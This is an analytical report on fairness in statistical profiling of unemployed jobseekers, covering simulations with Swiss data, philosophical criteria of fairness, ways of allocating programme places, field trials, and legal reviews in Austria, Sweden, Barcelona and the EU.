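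The constraints on gender never narrow the citizenship gap and usually widen it slightly. The largest increase, from 5.3 to 6.6 points, occurs under the Austrian rule with the best programme and five times the places. A constraint on gender also changes how much weight the model gives to related variables, such as past income, which can move non-citizens down the queue. A service that corrects its scores for one characteristic should therefore check the effects on others.

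### Flemish or Austrian priority?

The Austrian rule depends on the argument that programmes are wasted on people with poor prospects, which the simulation does not support. Without a fairness constraint, overall long-term unemployment is 38.6 per cent under both rules when people get the best programme. When programmes are random, it is 40.0 per cent under the Flemish rule and 40.2 per cent under the Austrian one. With five times the places, the rate is the same under both rules, at 34.6 per cent with the best programme and 38.3 per cent with a random one.

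The Flemish rule also does slightly better on equality, though the gender gap differs by only 0.1 to 0.3 points when the scores are unconstrained. The rules differ more clearly in some smaller groups. The Flemish rule narrows the gender gap most among married non-citizens, who tend to have the worst outcomes, while the Austrian rule does slightly better for groups with better average prospects.

Zezulka and Genin write that the Flemish rule is at least as good as the Austrian one at reducing the gender gap "regardless of other choices". This does not hold in their tables when the scores are constrained. With the best programme and the 2003 places, the gap for scores constrained by equal opportunity is 4.1 points under the Flemish rule and 3.9 under the Austrian one. For scores constrained by statistical parity, the gaps are 3.9 and 3.8 points. Once a constraint has made women's and men's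 scores similar, ranking by risk no longer favours women much.

These differences are far smaller than in the invented service, where the gap was 4 points under one rule and 17 under the other. In that service, care obligations alone explained the gender gap, the programme helped everyone equally, and 40 per cent of jobseekers could get a place. The Swiss jobseekers differ in many other ways, and few of them can get a place in an effective programme. A simple model can show that the choice of rule matters, but it can badly overstate the size of the effect.

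### Do the constraints raise overall unemployment?

In their abstract, Zezulka and Genin write that the constraints make targeting less effective and undermine efforts to lower both overall long-term unemployment and the gender gap. Their tables support this only for the gender gap. Under the Flemish rule with the best programme and the 2003 places, overall long-term unemployment is 38.6 per cent with each of the three scores. With five times the places, it is 34.6 per cent without a constraint and 34.5 per cent with either one. In the published tables, a constraint never raises overall long-term unemployment by more than 0.1 percentage points.

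Overall rates hardly change because the men who gain places benefit about as much as the women who lose them would have. Bearth and colleagues found something similar when they applied statistical parity to the programmes people receive, without using risk scores. Their most effective assignment gave people an average of 18.17 months in work over 31 months. A fairer version, which weakened the link between programme and a person's gender and nationality, gave 18.15. But they let any number of people attend each programme, so their result does not show how parity affects time in work when places are scarce.

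The number of places affects the overall rate much more. Offering five times as many places lowers it by 4.0 points under the Flemish rule with the best programme and no constraint. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* compares extra places with better predictions in German records. Most of the gain from prediction there comes from data on a person's past dealings with the employment agency, and other data add little. Under the paper's illustrative costs, a service should first obtain the most useful data and then spend mainly on places. However, the study counts how many people at risk the service reaches, and does not estimate how many of them avoid long-term unemployment because of the help.

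### How reliable are the simulated gaps?

The starting gap of 3.9 points comes from recorded outcomes, while every simulated gap comes from a model's estimates. If the model underestimates differences between people, the simulated gaps will look narrower than the starting gap even if nobody changes programme. A better starting point would be the model's estimate of the gap under the programmes people actually attended in 2003, but the published tables do not include it.

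The results for non-citizens suggest that this is a serious problem. With the Flemish rule, random programmes and no extra places, their rate of long-term unemployment falls from 51.5 to 47.3 per cent, or by about 490 people. Even if every place on a vocational, computer or language course went to a non-citizen, these courses would prevent only about 140 cases if they had their average effects. The rest of the fall would have to come from much larger effects on the people chosen or from the way the model estimates outcomes. Some of it could be real, since Knaus found that vocational training helps foreigners more than citizens. But he also found that foreigners gain little from language courses, which have the most places of the three.

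The same problem affects the claim that equal opportunity "slightly exacerbated" the gender gap, which compares a simulated gap of 4.1 points with a recorded gap of 3.9. Comparing 4.1 with 3.2 is safer, because both numbers come from the same model and only the queue differs.

Choosing the best programme for each person adds another source of error, because the simulation uses the same estimates to choose a programme and to judge the result. If the model overestimates how much a course helps someone, that person is more likely to get the course, and the simulation then counts the overestimate as a benefit. This favours choosing the best programme over assigning one at random, whether the scores are constrained or unconstrained, so it probably distorts the overall fall in long-term unemployment more than the comparison between scores.

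The simulated overall rate falls by 2.8 points under the Flemish rule with the best programme. Average effects can explain only a small part of that fall, since they imply that scrapping job-search training and employment programmes would lower the rate by about 0.6 points. Nearly all the rest depends on estimates of who benefits most or on the difference between recorded and estimated outcomes.

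The effects of programmes are hard to estimate for individuals. In one version of his analysis, Knaus estimated effects between −209 and 165 months of work over a period of only 31 months. He developed a more stable method to avoid such results. He also built simple rules for assigning people to programmes and tested them on people whose data had not been used to build the rules. The rules were not significantly better than sending everyone to vocational training or everyone to a computer course. He did not limit the number of places, so targeting might still be useful when only a few people can attend.

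Zezulka and Genin give no margin of error for the simulated gaps, which are based on a single split of the sample into two halves. Repeating the whole analysis on many random resamples of the data would show how much the 0.9-point difference between 3.2 and 4.1 varies. The direction of the difference may be more reliable than its size, since all the published comparisons agree on it. But those comparisons use the same people and the same estimated effects, so an error in those effects could affect all of them.

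### Would the result hold today?

The effect of a fairness constraint on unemployment depends on how well the programmes work. If they were half as effective, moving the same places from women to men would change the gap by about half as much. If they had no effect, the order of the queue would not affect the gap, and if they did harm, a constraint that moved women down the queue would protect those women.

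Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, studied programmes for Swiss jobseekers who became eligible for benefits in 2014 or early 2015. Among 113,329 citizens and permanent residents, they found that training courses, including language and computer courses, had no significant effect on employment or earnings in the third year after the programme began. Basic courses, such as training in job applications, had a negative effect. Temporary wage subsidies, which top up the pay of people who accept low-paid temporary jobs, had a small positive effect.

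Mascolo and colleagues also tried to improve the choice of who attends which programme, but found no gain when each programme kept the same share of people as in the records. They measured employment and earnings over a longer period and used broader categories of programme, so their results do not directly contradict the simulation. However, the results suggest that the courses in the simulation may have become less effective since 2003. If so, a queue based on risk scores would do less to narrow the gender gap, with or without a constraint.

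Five times as many places is also far more than the Swiss service has provided. In 2014 and 2015, more than half of jobseekers attended a programme within six months, about twice the share in 2003, but most of them were in wage subsidies or basic courses. Only about 5 per cent were in training courses, roughly the same share as in the vocational, computer and language courses of 2003. The gender gap of 0.9 points therefore applies to a hypothetical service with several times as much training.

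No employment service has tested the result by using constrained scores for some jobseekers and unconstrained scores for others. From 2012 to 2014, the canton of Fribourg gave caseworkers estimates of how long people would stay unemployed, but the simulation does not use the pilot's results. The simulation also seems to have no published replication or direct reply. Bearth and colleagues come closest, since they use the same records and cite the simulation, but they measure fairness by who gets which programme and do not report the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men. Zezulka and Genin have published their code, and other researchers can apply for the data, so a replication could start by adding the missing baseline and margins of error.

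## Should fairness be judged by the predictions, the programme places or the outcomes?

In the Swiss simulation, the scores that differed most between women and men narrowed the gender gap in long-term unemployment most. Whether these scores were fair depends on whether fairness is judged by the evidence behind each prediction, by who gets a place on a programme, or by who ends up out of work. Each standard has serious defenders, and the standards sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

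### Judging the predictions

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictions can be perfectly fair and still fail almost every criterion in the literature. He imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. They go to one of two rooms at random, and a model predicts each toss from the label alone. Suppose that in Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. The model predicts heads for every coin above 0.5, with these expected results:

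| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| Coins predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |

In Hedden's example, statistical parity, equal opportunity, separation and sufficiency tested on flags all fail, and unequal base rates cannot be the reason. They fail even though nobody could make better predictions and the predictions don't depend on a person's room. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Calibration within groups, which is slightly stronger than sufficiency, is the criterion that holds here. It requires, for example, that 60 per cent of the people with a score of 0.6 in each group have the outcome.

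Hedden does not think calibration alone makes a prediction fair. A Swiss service could give every non-citizen a score of 0.515 and every citizen a score of 0.357, which are the two groups' base rates. These scores would be calibrated, but they would ignore everything that distinguishes one non-citizen from another.

Hedden's position is that a society or a decision can be unjust even if the prediction is fair. It is therefore compatible with the objection that women and migrants did not end up in their groups at random, and that employers' discrimination is part of the reason for their higher risk. Giving a woman an accurate score of 0.6 does not mean approving of the discrimination, and if her score were lowered to 0.5, the service would be less able to see that she needs help.

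If Hedden is right, the most important thing the German study doesn't test is whether the scores match outcomes within each group. A service would also have to decide whether the scores should match the recorded risk or the risk people would face without a programme.

### Judging the places

Fabian Beigang's *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2022) separates the fairness of predictions from the fairness of decisions. A prediction is meant to be accurate and is unfair if it contains systematic errors about one group, while a decision distributes something of value and is unfair if the distribution conflicts with principles of justice. Better data may correct a biased model, but a service cannot determine from data alone whether to put people with the worst prospects ahead of people with middling ones.

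In *From Fair Predictions to Just Decisions?*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) make a similar division. They argue that prediction errors should not differ systematically between people, and that the service should justify its allocation by an explicit principle of justice, such as need. Three of these four researchers also worked on the German study, which takes a similar view.

The service also controls who gets a programme place. It cannot make an employer hire a woman of 55, but it can be held accountable for refusing her a course. The Flemish and Austrian rules give priority to different people based on the same scores, so a test of the scores alone would miss the decision that affects her most.

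A fair share of programme places is hard to define. Bearth and colleagues use the term action fairness for giving every group the same chance of each programme, but they describe a case where this would make no sense. If language courses teach only the local language, equal shares would send native speakers to lessons they do not need and keep them out of work for longer. A service could instead compare only people who need the course, but it would have to estimate who they are, so fair allocation would again depend on the quality of the predictions.

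### Judging the outcomes

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2022) objects to judging a decision procedure in isolation, an approach he calls formal fairness. He contrasts it with substantive fairness, which means starting from the social inequalities behind the decision and looking for reforms that would reduce them. The best reform may not involve the model at all. Citing Green, Zezulka and Genin note that programmes try to improve jobseekers' skills or match them with vacancies, while policies that create jobs are not considered.

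Zezulka and Genin argue that only policies and their effects can be just or unjust. Unemployment comes after the score, so a criterion based only on scores cannot show whether inequality grew. This applies even to criteria that are still satisfied once a service uses its model. A model that gives similar people similar scores will continue to do so whether the unemployment gap between women and men doubles or disappears. They do not propose a single correct measure of inequality or claim that fairness constraints always do harm, but they ask services to forecast honestly how the relevant inequalities will change.

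Fairness can be judged by outcomes even though they also depend on employers and the economy. The forecast holds these constant, so the service is accountable only for the difference its own policy makes.

### One place and two equal claims

In welfare economics, an ex ante judgement concerns people's chances, and an ex post judgement concerns what they end up with. Peter Diamond showed why the difference matters in a 1967 comment on John Harsanyi, who had argued that society should rank policies by the expected total of people's welfare. Diamond considered two people and one good that they cannot share. The expected total is the same whether one person gets the good outright or a fair coin toss decides who gets it, so Harsanyi's rule treats the two options as equally good. Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives both people a chance.

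Suppose Ana and Bea each have a 50 per cent risk of long-term unemployment, and a course would lower the risk to 30 per cent for whoever takes it. The first two rows of the table show Diamond's options when there is one place. In the third row, a coin toss determines whether the course runs with two places or not at all.

| | Ana's risk beforehand | Bea's risk beforehand | Expected long-term cases | Gap in risk afterwards |
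|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the place | 30% | 50% | 0.8 | 20 points |
| A coin decides who gets it | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | 20 points |
| A coin decides whether both or neither get one | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | None |

If the service picks Ana, a test of the predictions shows no problem, because both scores are correct. A measure of inequality that ignores names gives the same result as for the coin toss, since in both cases one woman has a place and the other does not. But Bea can still complain that she never had a chance. The last row separates equal chances from equal results, because Ana and Bea have the same chances as in the coin toss for one place but always end up equal.

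Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply that Bea is no better off for having lost a coin toss, and that lotteries are useful mainly as protection against favouritism. If a service chose the man in every tie between a man and a woman, the favouritism would eventually show in the gap between men's and women's outcomes. But comparing groups protects Bea only if the favouritism follows a group that somebody measures.

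The ranking is imprecise, even though exact ties are rare. Two of the German models were almost equally accurate, yet more than a quarter of the people in one model's top 10 per cent were missing from the other's. A lottery among people whose risks the model cannot reliably tell apart would give them equal chances of a place. If Bea's risk were clearly higher than Ana's, an even lottery would ignore Bea's greater need, but the service could weight the lottery in her favour.

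### Where the judgements conflict

The gap in long-term unemployment between women and men can widen even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 60 per cent risk of long-term unemployment for 1,000 women and a 40 per cent risk for 1,000 men. The service has 500 places on a course for a trade whose employers hardly ever hire women. The course lowers a man's risk by 20 percentage points and does nothing for a woman's, so the service gives every place to a man. As a result, 100 fewer men become long-term unemployed, and the gap grows from 20 to 30 percentage points.

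Hedden would not object to the predictions. Critics may find this too lenient on a service that has just increased inequality, but the accurate scores also make it possible to see that the service has bought a course that cannot help the people at higher risk. Judging fairness by the places requires a further principle about who should get them. Allocating by need would favour the women, who would gain nothing from a place, while allocating by benefit would favour the men.

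If fairness were judged by the gap alone, the service could return the gap to 20 points by cancelling the course, which would leave 100 more men out of work and help no woman. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit responds by considering a view that gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, without treating equality as valuable in itself. By that standard, the course is better than nothing, but one that helped somewhat fewer than 100 women might be better still. Reporting overall long-term unemployment alongside the gap, as Zezulka and Genin do, also answers the objection.

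Now consider a biased prediction followed by a narrower gap. Among 1,000 women, half have a risk of 60 per cent and half a risk of 50 per cent. Among 1,000 men, half have a risk of 60 per cent and half a risk of 40 per cent. The service has 250 places on a course that lowers anyone's risk by 20 points. With accurate scores, the 1,000 people at 60 per cent are tied, and a lottery gives each of them a one-in-four chance. But the model wrongly adds two points to every woman's score, so all the places go to women:

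| | Women's rate | Men's rate | Chance of a place, women at 60% risk | Chance of a place, men at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores and a lottery | 52.5% | 47.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Biased scores | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The course prevents 50 cases either way, and the bias removes the gap between the groups. But the men at 60 per cent are now in Bea's position and have no chance of a place on the course, even though their claim to one is equal.

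Someone who judges fairness by outcomes could reply that women started out behind, so the service had good reason to favour them. German law partly supports this reply, since employment services are meant to improve women's chances. But the service could get exactly the same result by keeping its scores accurate and openly giving women priority in a tie. The error produced equal rates only by luck, since with 500 places it would have lowered the women's rate to 45 per cent and left the men's at 50.

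In both cases, accurate scores help the service do what its critics want, which is a good reason to keep group corrections out of the predictions. But this does not justify judging the service by its predictions alone, because the harm or benefit came from how it allocated programme places.

### Ranking by risk or by expected benefit

Instead of ranking people by risk, a service can rank them by expected benefit, which is how much a programme would lower that risk. The two can produce different queues, as with these three hypothetical jobseekers:

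| | Risk without the course | Risk with the course | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Emil | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Femi | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

With two places, ranking by risk selects Dora and Emil and lowers the expected number of long-term cases by 0.25, but leaves out Femi, who would gain a lot from a little help. Ranking by benefit selects Emil and Femi and lowers the number by 0.35, but leaves out Dora, who has the greatest need. If Dora gains little because employers discriminate against her and will not hire her even with the qualification, ranking by benefit means that their discrimination also keeps her out of training.

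Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, point out that a risk score with a cutoff determines who gets help, but the caseworker must still choose the programme. Outcome-based matching, first proposed for placing refugees, makes both choices together. It estimates each person's outcome under every programme and finds the allocation with the highest total estimated outcome, given the number of places.

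Körtner and Bach change what the allocation maximises. If $\mu_j$ is the number of months that person $j$ can expect to work under the programme she gets, they maximise

$$\sum_j \frac{\mu_j^{\,1-\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ expresses aversion to inequality. At $\epsilon = 0$ this is simply total months in work. At $\epsilon = 1$ they use the logarithm of $\mu_j$ instead. An extra month for someone who expects $\mu$ months has a weight of $\mu^{-\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a month therefore counts twice as much for someone who expects 5 months of work as for someone who expects 20, and with $\epsilon = 1$ it counts four times as much. This puts Parfit's idea of priority into the allocation and leaves the predictions alone.

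They tried this on 62,475 jobseekers from the Swiss records of 2003, keeping each programme at or below its actual size. They estimated outcomes with a doubly robust method and divided people into quarters by how long they would work without a programme. Their estimates of the extra months in work from each programme are as follows:

| | Worst prospects | Second quarter | Third quarter | Best prospects |
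|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational training | 6.44 | 4.30 | 2.63 | −0.13 |
| Computer course | 5.21 | 3.97 | 3.35 | 1.05 |
| Language course | 1.66 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 2.23 |
| Job-search assistance | 0.67 | −0.87 | −1.63 | −2.19 |

Except for language courses, programmes help people with the worst prospects most. Like the Swiss simulation, these estimates give no support to the Austrian rule. They also mean that need and benefit often select the same jobseekers, so priority for the worst-off costs little:

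| Extra months in work, compared with no programmes | Worst prospects | Second quarter | Third quarter | Best prospects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 0$ | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 2.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Moving from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = 1$ gives the quarter of jobseekers with the worst prospects about 8,900 more months of work in total, and everyone else about 12,300 fewer. Only 6 per cent of all jobseekers change programme, but 14 per cent of those in the worst-off quarter do.

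The estimates may exaggerate how closely need and benefit coincide. The estimated benefit is the outcome with a programme minus the outcome without one. If the model underestimates how long someone would work without a programme, she is more likely to be placed in the worst-off quarter, and her estimated benefit is also too large. Like Zezulka and Genin, Körtner and Bach use the same estimates to allocate programmes and to evaluate the result, and their confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in those estimates.

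Their own simulation tested what happens when the people most in need are not those who benefit most. It kept the estimated prospects but replaced the programmes with an artificial one whose effects they could set. When people with good prospects tended to benefit most, maximising the total gain gave the worst-off quarter nothing. Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 gave them 0.76 months each, but reduced the average gain by 23 per cent. That reduction was 10 per cent when benefits were unrelated to prospects and 2 per cent when the worst-off benefited most.

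Priority for individuals also changes how much each group gains. Körtner and Bach compare foreigners whose native language is not German, French or Italian with everyone else. When $\epsilon$ rises from 0 to 1, the average gain rises from 1.09 to 1.47 months for these foreigners and falls from 0.84 to 0.64 months for the others. This makes the allocation less fair if programmes should benefit groups equally, but fairer if fairness is judged by final outcomes, because the foreigners started with worse prospects.

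Zezulka and Genin, who cite an earlier version of this work, suspect that risk scores are unnecessary and suggest looking directly for the best allocation. They also admit their own approach is paternalistic, because it ignores what jobseekers want. Matching by benefit is paternalistic for the same reason. This matters a good deal in Switzerland, where jobseekers cannot refuse a programme once the service has assigned them to it.

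### Equal access in practice

Bearth and colleagues tested action fairness on the same Swiss records, using rules simple enough to explain. They estimated how many months each person would work over a 31-month period under each programme. They then searched for the best three-level decision tree based on age, past earnings and whether the person has a degree.

To weaken the link with gender and nationality, they replaced each person's values with ranks within one of four groups, such as foreign women. Someone at the 30th percentile of earnings among foreign women then counts the same as someone at the 30th percentile among Swiss men. They adjusted the estimated outcomes in the same way. Finally, they converted the cutoffs back into years and francs, which produces a separate tree for each group.

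The table uses Cramér's V to measure how strongly a person's programme depends on her group, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

| | Average months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choices in 2003 | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Tree with gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with ranks within groups | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

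Leaving out gender and nationality helped much less than using ranks within groups. When Bearth and colleagues looked only at employment in the second year, leaving out these two variables made the allocation more dependent on group, raising Cramér's V from 0.263 to 0.379.

They conclude that making the assignments fairer worsens outcomes only slightly in this setting. That is correct, but mainly because the trees had little advantage to lose. Sending everyone to a computer course is perfectly equal and worsens the outcome by about 0.01 months per person. The adjusted tree's assignments also depend slightly more on group membership than the caseworkers' did, although caseworkers left three-quarters of jobseekers without a programme and the tree gives everyone a place.

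Although the average is stable, the adjusted tree makes 577 of 11,860 people worse off and 595 better off than the tree that leaves out gender and nationality. The 185 people with the largest losses each lose about two months of work. Both those who gain and those who lose are older than the people whose prospects do not change, and they earned much less before losing their jobs. Equal access therefore mostly moved better-suited courses from some disadvantaged people to others.

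Separate trees also mean that two people of the same age, with the same degree and the same past earnings, may get different courses because one is a Swiss man and the other a foreign woman. One defence is that the same salary can represent a different level of success in groups that employers pay unequally. But anyone who thinks fairness means treating the same evidence in the same way will not accept it.

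### When places are scarce

A service with few places can allocate them through a strict queue or a weighted system. In a strict queue, everyone in the top category of jobseekers gets a place before anyone in the next, and people in the category where places run out have equal chances of getting one of those left. A weighted system reserves a fixed share of places for each category. Moon and Guha (2026) compare the two methods mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*.

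For example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men are at high risk. The last row reserves 70 per cent of places for people at high risk and 30 per cent for everyone else:

| | Women with a place | Men with a place | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict queue, 100 places | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2 points | 1.50 |
| Strict queue, 500 places | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10 points | 1.50 |
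| Strict queue, 1,500 places | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3 points | 1.05 |
| Reserved shares, 100 places | 5.6% | 4.4% | 1 point | 1.27 |

With 100 places, an official may consider the difference of two percentage points between women's and men's chances negligible, but a man on the register may notice that women are one and a half times as likely to get a place. Moon and Guha found the same contrast in data on homeless people in a North American city. If families had priority and housing was available for 5 per cent of people, 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of others would get it. The difference is about one percentage point, but refugees would be 26 per cent more likely to get housing. Reserving 30 per cent of the housing for single adults reduced this relative difference to 13 per cent.

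Moon and Guha warn that relative gaps under a strict queue can grow without limit as resources become scarce. This can happen only if one group is almost absent from the top category. Otherwise the ratio stays constant while there are only enough places for that category, as in the first two rows of the table. The ratio also does not show that, in the example, reserved shares give 30 places to people at lower risk while 430 people at high risk go without. Moon and Guha recognise a similar problem with lotteries, which offer a stronger form of procedural fairness but may be hard to defend when some people's needs are much more urgent than others'.

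The way a service values outcomes can also determine whether it should spend money on programme places or on predictions. The German example in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* gives no extra weight to reaching the people who will be out of work longest. The paper's other example, cash transfers in Ethiopia, compares two ways of valuing outcomes. It starts from a programme that has survey data on 20 per cent of households and pays transfers to 5 per cent.

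If the planner counts the poor households that receive a transfer, this balance is about right. If transfers to poorer households count for more, the planner should spend less on transfers and more on surveys. These weights come from the same family of functions that Körtner and Bach use. Nobody has repeated the comparison for German jobseekers, but if the result carried over, a service that gave priority to the worst-off would have more reason to invest in accurate predictions than one that only counted cases.

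## How has fairness been checked in systems in use, and what would a sound check need?

Field trials have tested whether caseworkers use predictions and whether jobseekers then find work sooner. Official reviews have mostly examined whether a system breaks data protection law. None of the trials or reviews described here was designed to measure whether using a model changes the gap in long-term unemployment between groups. A randomised trial could measure this, but it would need far more people than the Swiss trials had.

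### Two Swiss trials

Swiss employment services do not currently use statistical profiling. Räz notes that their strategy for 2030 includes plans for a tool to analyse job prospects, though its form is still unclear. Two earlier tools reached field trials.

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a 2005 trial of a prediction tool in 21 offices. For each jobseeker and each type of programme, the tool estimated how many months of stable work the person would have over the next year if they started that programme now. It did not score the risk of long-term unemployment. The researchers randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers in each office access to the estimates. They randomised caseworkers rather than clients because a caseworker who saw estimates for only some clients might apply them to the others.

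The trial covered 35,390 jobseekers, but caseworkers with access looked at the estimates for only 37 per cent of their clients. They chose the programme with the highest estimate for 12 per cent of clients, as often as caseworkers who could not see the estimates. Behncke and colleagues found no clear effect on employment, but this is little evidence about the quality of the recommendations, because hardly anyone followed them. They give their main results by region and by when people registered, without a comparison by gender or nationality. Such a comparison would have revealed little, because estimates that did not change caseworkers' decisions were unlikely to change a gap between groups.

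Caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg did respond to a forecast of how long each person would be unemployed. In *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung*, Arni and Schiprowski (2015) tested a tool that showed caseworkers this forecast in a random half of about 5,500 cases. Among people who registered from October 2013, those whose caseworker was shown the forecast were more likely to accept a job within three, six and nine months.

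The forecasts were often wrong. When the researchers built the tool, they had followed people for at most 140 days, so they had to estimate the final length of unemployment in 90 per cent of cases. Even so, the forecast was more accurate than the caseworker's estimate in about 60 per cent of cases.

Arni and Schiprowski examined the effect by group and found that men and middle-aged people accounted for most of it. Women had the higher rate of long-term unemployment in the Swiss records from 2003, so the tool could have widened the gender gap if it helped men more than women. But finding a clear effect for men and an unclear one for women does not prove that the two effects differ. That requires testing the difference directly, and a test of the gap in long-term unemployment would also need outcomes at twelve months.

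Caseworkers gave more intensive counselling after an optimistic forecast, so a group with worse forecasts could receive less attention, which is the reverse of the Flemish rule. The forecast did not change who was sent on a programme or how often people were sanctioned.

### What the Austrian courts decided

The dispute over AMAS, the Austrian system, ended in the employment service's favour. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its use was due to become compulsory in January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the service that December. The authority appealed, and on 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) sent the case back for a new decision. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the lower court again ruled for the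 service on 1 September 2025.

The courts mainly considered whether the law allowed the service to process the data and whether the score would in effect determine the decision. On the first question, the Supreme Administrative Court found the employment service law clear enough about which data the service may use and for what purpose, according to an extract from the 2023 ruling published on gesetzefinden.at (2023). On the second, the lower court concluded that the score would not determine the decision, because advisers interviewed each jobseeker and made the final decision themselves. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that advisers were trained to assess prospects themselves and could correct the system's values.

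These findings concern data protection, so they do not show whether the errors fell equally on women and men. Advisers' permission to correct a score also does not show how often they would have done so. Caseworkers in the 21 Swiss offices ignored the tool, while those in Fribourg took the forecast into account in their own estimates.

The tool is no longer available, although Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting its continued use. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had forced the service to delete everything it had developed, and that the service's head has ruled out reviving the tool. Researchers can still test a version rebuilt from published coefficients, as Achterhold and colleagues did with data on young jobseekers in Vienna.

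### Sweden and Barcelona

The Swedish employment service uses a statistical tool to help decide who joins *Rusta och matcha* ("equip and match"), a programme for people who are long-term unemployed or need more help with their job search. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) lists country of birth, disability, gender, age and education among the characteristics the tool uses. It also repeats press reports that the tool is inaccurate, that jobseekers do not know it has profiled them, and that caseworkers do not understand it.

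In November 2026 the data protection authority, IMY, opened a review. It will examine whether the tool is lawful and necessary, how it works, whether it makes automated decisions and whether jobseekers have been told how it uses their data. IMY scheduled the first inspection for 24 November. *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* (Wallenrud, 2026) reports that IMY also planned to interview caseworkers in the following weeks, which could show how far they rely on the tool. The review's questions do not cover later long-term unemployment or gaps between groups. The review could still have serious consequences. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a model for detecting benefit fraud after IMY intervened.

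In *Applied and Filtered*, an audit from Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell (2026) did measure gaps, but in how the city's employment agency, Barcelona Activa, shortlists candidates for employers rather than in predictions of long-term unemployment. Staff search a commercial platform, review the profiles it returns and draw up the shortlist. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022.

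Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, so the overall result looked nearly equal. Larger differences appeared within particular kinds of job:

| Share shortlisted | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |

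Spanish candidates were also more likely to reach the shortlist: 10.3 per cent did, compared with 5.8 per cent of candidates from other EU countries and 6.5 per cent of those from outside the EU. The figures by origin may be unreliable, because Galdón-Clavell reports that the agency forwarded 0.077 per cent of the 242 non-EU candidates to employers, which is less than one person.

The audit has no data on candidates' qualifications or experience, so it cannot show how much of each gap comes from the platform, the staff or differences between candidates. Its significance tests also treat pairings as independent, although one person can appear many times, so the results probably look more certain than they are. The audit is weakest on outcomes, since its data mark some people as hired, but the agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist, and the audit does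 not track anyone's later unemployment.

### Which legal duties apply

EU equality directives, which member states have put into national law, cover access to vocational guidance and training. They distinguish direct discrimination, where someone is treated worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A service can justify indirect discrimination if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Direct discrimination by sex or ethnic origin is much harder to justify, so using a model that denies a woman a training place partly because she is a woman carries more legal risk than using one that relies on her work history.

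The law does not specify which fairness criterion to use. Galdón-Clavell notes that EU law has no numerical threshold for discrimination, unlike American guidelines, which treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Such a ratio also depends on which outcome it compares. For full-time jobs in Barcelona, women's rate of being shortlisted was 0.76 times men's, but their rate of *not* being shortlisted was only 1.03 times men's. The groups protected by law also do not always match those in the studies. The German data record nationality, but the EU directive on racial and ethnic origin does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Other EU rules do protect citizens of member states.

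As of December 2026, the main duties are as follows:

| Law | In force for profiling? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Equality law | Yes | No direct discrimination, and no unjustified indirect discrimination |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes | A legal basis, no more data than necessary, clear information, and limits on fully automated decisions |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 | Risk management, records of use, human oversight and monitoring after release |

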